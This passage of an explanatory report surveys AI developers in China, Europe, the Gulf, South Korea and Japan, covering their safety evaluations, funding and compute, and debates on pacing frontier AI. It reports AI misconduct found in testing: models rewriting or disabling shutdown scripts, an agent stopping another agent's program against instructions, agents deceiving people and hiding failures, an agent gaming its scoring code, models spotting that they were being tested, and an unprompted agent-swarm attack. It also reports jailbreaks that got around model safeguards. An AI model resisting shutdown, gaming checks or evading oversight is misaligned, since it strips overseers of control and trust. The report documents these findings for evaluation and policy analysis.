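| Organisation | Framework | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, with Concordia AI | Published, on other developers' models |
| Z.ai | Guidance for open-weight models, with Concordia AI | Worked with Concordia AI on risks from its models |
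| DeepSeek | None known | Paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro |
| Tencent | None known | Worked with Alice and Fangcun AI to review Hy4 |
| Moonshot | None known | Its own cyber score for K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Xiaomi | None known | None known |

The Tencent entry and the tests listed for Z.ai come from Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, which describes outside assessment as increasingly common among Chinese developers. Alice is an Israeli-American start-up, and Fangcun AI is a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University.

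Z.ai has gone furthest in letting safety affect a release, delaying GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra tests. A Concordia AI researcher believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open-weights release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks and completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic restricts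 because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's results also suggest weak safeguards. A staged release can still give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the model, though two weeks is a short time to do that.

### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek has commissioned more detailed tests than any other Chinese developer. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the official August version with the April preview, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models.

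| Area | Main finding for V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but can't complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may make some dual-use work easier |
| Chemical risks | Has substantial knowledge, but isn't the strongest model tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Avoids harmful persuasion more than the preview did, but clearly less than the other models |
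| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long |

In the result that attracted the most press attention, V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without added safeguards and in 12% with them. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's replies cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The safeguards improved its robustness to jailbreaks by 18 to 47 points.

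These safeguards are separate from the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave the safeguards out. The 40% figure is the relevant one for that user. Concordia AI draws much the same conclusion, and warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities isn't necessarily safer to deploy.

Fangcun AI got a similar result for DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash-1017. The Straits Times article *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown.

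The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no strong tendency to preserve itself. Fangcun AI's researchers also attribute the behaviour to task completion. This is somewhat reassuring, because clear instructions are easy to give. But a 2% rate could still be a serious problem for a company running thousands of agents. In a separate test, the model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it.

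Both evaluators warn that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested. This could bias the results either way, since a model might behave better because it expects to be watched, or resist shutdown because it treats the scenario as fiction. Fudan University researchers found in November that several leading Chinese and Western models could recognise safety tests, so results for American models are also harder to interpret.

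Payment is a smaller problem than it might seem, because DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not change or block the findings, and Concordia AI published a result that embarrassed its client. Concordia AI may still want more work from DeepSeek, and it has worked closely with Z.ai, whose model is in the comparison. Fangcun AI's similar shutdown result is useful because DeepSeek gave Fangcun AI no money or special access.

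The choice of tests is a bigger weakness. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro only through an API, as a customer would use it. Yet its joint document with Z.ai says developers should treat tests of maliciously retrained versions as a "necessary step" before publishing weights. The findings therefore don't show how dangerous a skilled attacker could make V4 Pro. They also came out more than three months after the model's official release, when DeepSeek was already phasing it out.

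### Scorecards

The best-known scorecard for AI companies is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The July 2025 edition covered seven companies. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and DeepSeek got an F, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. In the December 2025 edition, Z.ai and DeepSeek rose to a D, level with Meta and xAI, and Alibaba got a D−. By this measure, the Chinese developers were well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but about as good as the weaker American companies. These grades predate the tests and the open-weight framework that Chinese developers helped to produce in 2026.

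The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so it can't reliably distinguish a company that tests privately from one that doesn't test. It also gives credit for written policies, which a company may not follow. Reuters found at least 20 studies in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control on its own. American companies with better grades have had such escapes, but this doesn't show that the Chinese companies are safer, because American models are more capable and Chinese companies may disclose fewer incidents.

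DeepSeek can do badly on this index and well on the Beijing institute's benchmark because the index rates the company's practices, while the benchmark measures how its models respond. Someone deciding whether to use a DeepSeek model should give more weight to the benchmark. The index is more relevant for predicting what DeepSeek would do if its next model turned out to be dangerous.

### Does silence count against a developer?

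Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers do more safety work than they publish. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyber offence. The report relied on one unnamed source, and DeepSeek didn't publish the results. Chinese companies also submit their required assessments to regulators rather than publishing them. They might reasonably worry that a published finding of dangerous cyber ability would invite American sanctions or trouble at home.

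The opposite view is that outsiders should count missing evidence against a developer, because they can't rely on tests they can't see. This argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that publishes weights can't reverse that decision, and it decides for everyone the model could harm, so it is fair to expect the company to show its evidence first. A summary of the results takes little work to publish and needn't include details that would help an attacker.

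A developer not reporting any testing is fairly weak evidence that it did none, but it is a good reason not to trust a release. A government can accept that DeepSeek probably tested its models in 2025 and still refuse to rely on those tests.

Silence from a Chinese developer is also becoming more informative. When almost no Chinese developer published such results, a company that kept quiet was only following local custom. Now that DeepSeek has paid for public tests and Z.ai has explained a delay on safety grounds, it is harder to argue that Chinese developers can't be open about these risks. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money than either company, so cost is an especially weak reason for them not to publish.

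## Mistral AI and the state-backed efforts in the Gulf, South Korea and Japan

Outside China and the English-speaking countries, no organisation has both the capability and the means to build AGI. Mistral AI, in Paris, comes closest on capability. The Gulf states have money and electricity, but they depend on American licences for chips. South Korea's national models are a long way behind, yet two Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. (The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC control even scarcer inputs, but neither builds general AI models.)

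### Mistral Large 4

Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. Its flagship, Mistral Large 4, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026. It published the weights on 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

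Artificial Analysis called the preview the most intelligent model from outside the US and China, but several Chinese open-weight models beat it. The table gives scores on version 4.3.2 of the index. The figures below the top two rows are from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

| Model | Country | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
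| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 58 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 55 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | $2.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 42 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | France | 38 | $1.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | China | 36 | $0.67 |

Mistral's model compares least favourably with GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters and costs less than a quarter as much per task. Mistral charged half price at launch, but GLM-5.3-Flash still cost less than half as much.

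Mistral kept training Large 4 for three more weeks before it published the weights. Mistral reports that this raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, one point ahead of GLM-5.3 and the best of any open-weight model at the time. The lead lasted about a week, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November. Moonshot reports a score of 65.7% on the same test, though with its own set-up. Mistral also reports blind comparisons of code in which graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

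Mistral promotes Large 4 most strongly for cybersecurity. The preview scored 82% on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it, the highest score of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1% and 0% because they refused tasks. They mostly attempted the other two tests in Artificial Analysis' cyber index, and both beat Large 4 on them. On one of these, Astra scored 37% and Large 4 scored 16%. These results show that Large 4 is willing to do this work, which defenders may need, but not that it is the best at it. Mistral claims to lead open-weight models in defensive security, but its own chart of the cyber index ranks Large 4 third, behind models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

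Mistral also reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured for an open-weight model. The same chart lists GLM-5.3 at 87%, but the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it set. Mistral used public collections of harmful requests, which may not show how a model responds to an attacker who hides their intentions.

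Before publishing the weights, Mistral let security companies and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions, much as Z.ai had let security partners test GLM-5.3.

### Money, data centres and the army

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The European Commission is among the fund's backers, and Luxembourg and the French state bank Bpifrance also invested. ASML had paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the company in 2025. The public stakes give governments an interest in Mistral's survival, but they aren't evidence that any government directs its research.

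Mistral expects annual recurring revenue of more than $1 billion this year, according to Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet*. Moonshot reached about the same level in August, so Mistral is not small compared with the Chinese start-ups.

Mistral's computing capacity is harder to judge because most of what it plans hasn't been built yet. The company has been training models since early 2026 at a 40-megawatt site in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, VentureBeat reports. A 10-megawatt site for serving customers was due to open nearby in the third quarter. Mistral is spending €4 billion on sites in France and Sweden and plans to have 200 megawatts by 2027 and 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026).

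Mistral's borrowing gives an idea of what this will cost. The company raised $830 million in debt for a data centre outside Paris, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). If that paid for the 40-megawatt site and its chips, each megawatt cost about $21 million. At that price, 200 megawatts would cost about $4.2 billion, which the current programme could cover. A gigawatt would cost about $21 billion, several times the total Mistral has raised.

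Mensch has also said that the compute Mistral owns will grow "around 100%" in five years. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* interprets this as a doubling, but going from 40 megawatts to a gigawatt would be a 25-fold increase. Mensch was explaining that Mistral wants to rely entirely on its own capacity, so he may have meant that it will own close to 100% of the compute it uses.

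Mistral works openly with the French armed forces. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that the company signed an agreement with the armed forces ministry in January 2026, and that the ministry's defence AI agency, Amiad, manages the agreement. By the standard applied to Chinese companies, this is better evidence of a military tie than any public document about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

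### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so it applies to DeepSeek and OpenAI as well as Mistral. Since August 2025, these developers have had four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
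- publish a summary of the training data

A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

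Large 4 is probably above the threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each rated at about 2.5 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks, and training a flagship model could easily take longer.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU AI Office a frontier safety framework. Mistral signed in 2025, while the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The regulator can use an unpublished framework to check Mistral's promises, but it doesn't help outsiders much. Developers of open-weight models also find it hard to report incidents as required, because they may never hear about them.

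Mistral has also tried to influence these rules. It lobbied for lighter duties on model developers while the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023, and in July 2025 Mensch joined dozens of other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of it for two years. The Act passed with binding duties for the largest models, so Mistral has had some, but limited, influence.

### Does Europe need its own developer?

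Supporters of European independence argue that a foreign government can cut off access to a foreign model. Their main example is the short-lived American order in June 2026 that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models. A hospital or bank can't easily plan around the possibility of another such order.

Chinese open-weight models partly answer this worry, since nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Mistral itself offers to host one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in its own data centres, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Mensch replies that customers also need the next version, that upgrades from Chinese developers are uncertain, and that Beijing could restrict exports. Alibaba strengthened his case by withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max after publishing those of its previous flagship.

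One objection is that Europe can't afford to match the scale of American AI investment. By June 2026 Mistral had raised about $4 billion, against $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. Mistral's September round added about $3.5 billion, which still leaves OpenAI's total about 25 times as large. American spending on AI infrastructure is expected to reach $1 trillion this year, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

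Mensch made a more modest comparison, telling the Financial Times that the new money would give Mistral about as much compute as the Chinese laboratories have. This is plausible for some of them. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts could run around 100,000 Blackwell chips. Their combined rated speed at 4-bit precision would be about three times that of the 160,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia. But DeepSeek has other plans too, Mistral will rent some of its capacity to customers, and Alibaba wants more than 20 gigawatts by 2032.

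The objection is therefore strong against the idea that Mistral will reach AGI first, but much weaker against the idea that it can keep Europe supplied with a good model. Large 4 would be useful in an emergency even if it stayed a year behind. Mistral isn't fully independent, because it trains on Nvidia chips, which the US government could stop Nvidia from selling to Europe. IO+ and other supporters of the company emphasise data centres in Europe, but those need new American chips every few years. IO+ also reports that Mistral plans to build a separate 1.4-gigawatt campus in France with Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund.

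### LeCun's different method

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks making language models larger won't produce human-level intelligence. He has set up a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to build world models instead. While a language model learns to predict the next word, LeCun's systems learn from video and other sensor data to predict how a situation will change. They predict a compressed description of the situation that leaves out details such as the movement of every leaf. A machine could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

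AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026, before it had a product, and described its work as long-term research. The sum is large for a new company but less than a third of Mistral's September round. AMI doesn't yet meet the capability criterion. Language benchmarks would be a poor test of when it does, and better evidence would be robots or planning systems that learn new tasks from much less data than their rivals need. If LeCun is right, the current ranking of developers matters less than it seems to, but most of the evidence since 2023 favours language models, which have improved much faster than he expected.

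### Models from Abu Dhabi

The Gulf states build some models of their own, but their plans to host computing capacity are much larger.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, was briefly among the leading open-weight developers. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for the much better V3 fifteen months later. TII had the chips and the money in 2023 but lacked the methods DeepSeek developed. It has since concentrated on small models. The largest in its Falcon-H1 series, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters.

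Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, makes a series of models called K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2025 it released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model that it claimed matched far larger models at reasoning. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some test questions had appeared in the training data and that the comparison with other models unfairly favoured K2 Think. The model was also a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so it was weak evidence that Abu Dhabi could build a strong model alone.

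K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2025, is better evidence because MBZUAI trained it from scratch. The university published the model's training data and code as well as its weights, so others can check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Few developers publish that much. MBZUAI's best claim to significance is therefore this open research, since its models are well below the frontier.

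### Gulf data centres and who controls the chips

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are to operate. The cluster is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and an Arabic model, ALLaM. Mistral announced a collaboration with Humain in August 2026.

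The announced capacity is far larger than anything known to be running.

| Project | In use, or due first | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France and Sweden | 40 MW in use; 10 MW due in the third quarter of 2026 | 200 MW by 2027; 1 GW by 2030 |
| MGX, Mistral and Nvidia, France | After 2027 | 1.4 GW before 2030 |
| Stargate UAE | 200 MW due in 2026 | 1 GW, on a 5 GW campus |
| Humain | Two sites of up to 100 MW each, due in early 2026 | 1.9 GW by 2030; about 6 GW by 2034 |

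Mistral's 40 megawatts is the best-supported figure because the company has described training there and has since released a model trained in its own European data centres. A due date for a Gulf site is much weaker evidence, since even a finished building may be waiting for power or chips. Satellite photographs show halls and cooling equipment but not what is inside the halls. The best evidence would be a licence for a stated number of chips, followed by a customer's confirmation that it is using them.

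Nvidia needs an American licence to ship advanced chips to either country. In May 2025 the Trump administration reached a preliminary agreement that could let the UAE import up to 500,000 a year, reportedly with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy only the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third as much as Stargate's first phase. American operators such as Microsoft have separate licences.

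The requirements are meant to stop the buyer from passing chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them without permission. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also applies to Gulf sites that serve Chinese-owned companies. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

Control of the chips is therefore divided. Abu Dhabi has the land, buildings and electricity, American companies run much of the computing, and Washington decides whether more chips arrive. Supporters argue that this arrangement keeps the Gulf from turning to Huawei. Critics worry that a government with close ties to Beijing will have some of the world's most valuable chips, and perhaps the weights of American models, on its territory. Installing the chips would reduce Washington's influence but not end it, because the chips would be out of date within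 a few years.

G42 and Humain only partly meet the criterion of means, because the US government could stop their growth. If their data centres open on schedule, they could become important to AGI by supplying OpenAI and others with electricity and space sooner than American sites can. Abu Dhabi also has a financial stake in frontier AI companies through MGX, which has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

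### South Korea's national competition

South Korea's government has organised a contest to produce national foundation models. It began in June 2025 and aims to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Teams receive access to chips and data, and the government eliminates some teams after each evaluation.

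1. The government chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage.
2. In January 2026 it scored them out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert panel and 25 for users' opinions. It also required teams to train their models from scratch.
3. It eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry said Naver had fine-tuned existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*.
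4. It offered one extra place. Naver, NC AI and the internet company Kakao declined to apply, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports, and the start-up Motif Technologies later joined.
5. In August it used the same 40/35/25 split and eliminated Motif, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.
6. It planned to choose two winners by the end of 2026 and concentrate its support on them.

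The August decision was controversial because Motif had by far the best score on the Artificial Analysis index. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores below. The last column compares them with Claude Opus 5's 63 points that month, assuming all the scores come from the same version of the index.

| Team | Model | Score | Share of Opus 5's score | Result |
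|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 75% | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 59% | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 56% | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 49% | Advanced |

If the government had awarded the 40 benchmark points in proportion to these scores, Motif would have got 40 and LG about 26. LG would then have needed to beat Motif by more than 14 points in the expert and user evaluations, which were worth 60 points together. That is possible, particularly since LG came first in all three categories in January and is building models for industries such as chemicals and power generation. The government's benchmarks may also have differed from the index. Motif asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores and criteria, which would show how the points were awarded. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days.

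None of the remaining teams is near the 95% target on this measure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with 60 points each, would have just reached it. South Korea could therefore get much closer by fine-tuning a Chinese open-weight model, but the government said it disqualified Naver for doing that. The rule makes more sense if the purpose is to learn how to train models without foreign help than if it is to have the best possible model soon.

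By 30 September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation and considering a separate project to build a frontier model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the competition would continue and that South Korea should pursue both. The ministry said it hadn't decided to end the competition or to set up a special company for the new project. A single project would at least avoid dividing scarce chips among several teams. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. About 50,000 of them would come through the government, but most of the total would be for companies' own use.

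### Korean memory

South Korea is far more important as a supplier of memory chips than as a developer of AI models. SK Hynix shipped 62% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung 17%, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Micron, an American company, shipped the rest. A long stoppage at SK Hynix would therefore delay American AI developers.

The two companies meet the criterion of controlling an input, but they can't use that control freely. The American ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China applies to them because they make the memory with American technology, and they also need Nvidia's orders. In a dispute, South Korea could probably use this control to get better access to chips or models, but withholding memory altogether would be very costly.

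Samsung's investment in Mistral connects a memory supplier with a model developer that must buy a lot of hardware. Mensch has said the agreement allows for further collaboration, though neither company has announced a deal to supply memory.

### Japan

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up founded in 2023 by former Google researchers and a former diplomat, does Japan's most interesting work relevant to AGI. It tries to automate AI research instead of training the largest models. Its AI Scientist, released in 2024, proposes an idea, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and drafts a paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers generated by a later version to a workshop at a leading AI conference. One passed peer review, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, so the acceptance was stronger evidence of competence than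 of originality.

The same year, Sakana and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that work. Its score on a software benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. This is a limited form of self-improvement, because the agent improved its tools and working methods but not the underlying language model, which came from the American company Anthropic.

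Another Sakana project shows why outsiders should test such systems. In February 2025 the company claimed that an AI agent had made some chip programs 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon found that the agent had exploited a fault in the scoring code, and Sakana acknowledged the mistake. Sakana has influenced research on automated science, but it doesn't meet the capability criterion.

Japan's is one of the better-funded national efforts. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6.4 billion) over five years on a domestic model of about a trillion parameters. A new company including SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks would build it. Alibaba's capital spending in a single quarter of 2026 slightly exceeded that five-year total. SoftBank, Japan's largest AI investor, had by then put more than $30 billion into OpenAI,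 far more than it has put into frontier models in Japan. Japan also has strong makers of chipmaking equipment and materials, such as Tokyo Electron, which give it some control over the inputs to chip production.

### Who has published a safety framework

G42 and Naver have both published frontier safety frameworks, which most Chinese developers have not done. Naver's 2024 framework calls for testing its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. G42's February 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks and links them to levels of security and deployment controls.

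Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, so G42 and Naver both scored in that low range. G42 scored 25% on the criterion of having a dedicated risk executive, where the median was zero, because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

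The ratings cover only what companies have promised in writing. All 12 scored under 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a framework leaves this out, an outsider can't tell from it when the company would stop.

Mistral, TII and Samsung were not among the 12, although all three had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Mistral's missing framework matters most, because Mistral has the strongest models of the three and publishes their weights. G42 and Naver have published frameworks but have much less occasion to use them, because G42 mostly hosts other companies' models and Naver is no longer in the national competition.

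### India, Russia and Israel

India, Russia and Israel all have capable AI companies, but none has a developer that clearly meets any of the four criteria. India's best-known developer, Sarvam AI, trains Indian-language models that are well below the frontier, and the government's shared pool of tens of thousands of chips is modest by American or Chinese standards. India controls no input that others lack, though its huge market and its hosting of the February 2026 AI summit give its government some influence on rules. Russia's Sber and Yandex build competent Russian-language models, and in 2025 Sber published the weights of one with about 700 billion parameters. Sanctions keep both companies short of chips, few foreigners depend on their products, and they have little influence on safety practice abroad. Israel has excellent researchers, but the models from its start-up AI21 Labs are also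 behind the leaders. Engineers in Israel design much of Nvidia's networking equipment, an important input, but an American company controls it. Israel comes closest on safety practice, because it has security firms that test other developers' models. One of them, Alice, helped to review Tencent's Hy4. Any of the three countries could quickly become significant if it obtained a very large supply of chips or if a cheaper route to AGI appeared. Israel's researchers put it in the best position to benefit from a cheaper route.

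## What the capability gap means for international safety agreements

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in September 2026, and his case depends heavily on how far behind China is. If Chinese developers trail by only a few months, he thinks American ones can slow down by only a few months.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that frontier companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doesn't propose to halt training. His argument about China has three premises:

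1. Slowing down reduces the risk from advanced AI.
2. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.
3. Democracies should therefore make their lead as large as possible.

People in Washington often draw the stronger conclusion that the US should widen its lead first and slow down later. Several told Qian that stricter export controls and defences against distillation would make the US more comfortable with pacing. Amodei says his steps don't have to happen in strict order, so he isn't committed to waiting.

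### Does slowing down reduce the risk?

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

His main example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

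The premise is plausible, but only if developers spend the time on safety. A company could postpone a launch and use the extra months to make the model more capable. Chips would also keep accumulating during a slowdown, so progress could jump when it ended.

The definition of pacing also matters. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country. A company that delayed a finished model's release for tests, but used it internally to build the next one, might meet Amodei's definition while capabilities rose as fast as before. The second, stricter definition fits his argument better because he is most worried about AI that helps to build better AI.

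### How much slowing a lead allows

Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Suppose that American developers reach each new level of capability 12 months later than they otherwise would. What happens next depends on the size of the lead and on whether Chinese developers slow down too. If L is the lead in months, D is the American delay and s is the share of that delay that Chinese developers also suffer, then:

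lead afterwards = L − D × (1 − s)

| Lead at the start | China keeps its pace (s = 0) | China suffers half the delay (s = 0.5) | China suffers all of it (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 8 months ahead | China 2 months ahead | US 4 months ahead |
| 7 months | China 5 months ahead | US 1 month ahead | US 7 months ahead |
| 14 months | US 2 months ahead | US 8 months ahead | US 14 months ahead |

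If China keeps its pace, American developers could delay by 12 months and keep their lead only if the gap is near the top of Epoch's range. Even with a smaller gap, China might not take the lead quickly. If American developers worked at half speed, they would take two years to fall 12 months behind schedule. Chinese developers would catch up after eight months if they started four months behind, or after 14 months if they started seven months behind.

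Chinese developers would suffer some of the delay if they depend on American models, whether by training on those models' answers or by copying ideas from American products. Nobody knows how large that share would be. Anthropic's account of mass distillation suggests a large share, while Nathan Lambert's doubts about distillation's role in GLM-5.3 suggest a smaller one.

The last column is also too favourable to the US. A developer that learns from Claude can keep learning from the existing version after Anthropic stops improving it. If the developer depends completely on copying, the gap is more likely to shrink towards zero and stay there, because the developer will have nothing left to copy once it catches up.

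Amodei's policies could therefore work against each other. Defences against distillation lengthen the US lead, but they also push Chinese developers to do without American models. In an invented example, a seven-month lead and an s of 0.5 would leave the US one month ahead after a 12-month delay. If better defences raised the lead to ten months but cut s to zero, the US would end up two months behind. Anyone who wants to use the lead for a slowdown should care about both the size of the lead and s.

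The usual lag figures may also understate how much American developers could slow down without being overtaken. They measure how long ago American models had the capabilities that rival models have now. Overtaking depends on how long rivals would need to reach the current American level, which can be about twice as long. Unreleased American models may add to this gap.

### Is overtaking the right test?

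Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to cover, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. This is a strong objection to treating a one-month lead as decisive, but it is weaker if AI soon speeds up its own development, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

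Some critics doubt that China is racing at all. Lawfare regards Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia H200 purchases as the clearest sign that it isn't in an all-out sprint to AGI, since a government that wanted the best models above all else would let its companies buy the better chip. But a government preparing for a long race might also discourage those purchases, to build up its own chip industry. Amodei's premise doesn't depend on a sprint, because Chinese developers could overtake a slower American industry at their current pace.

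### Should the lead come first?

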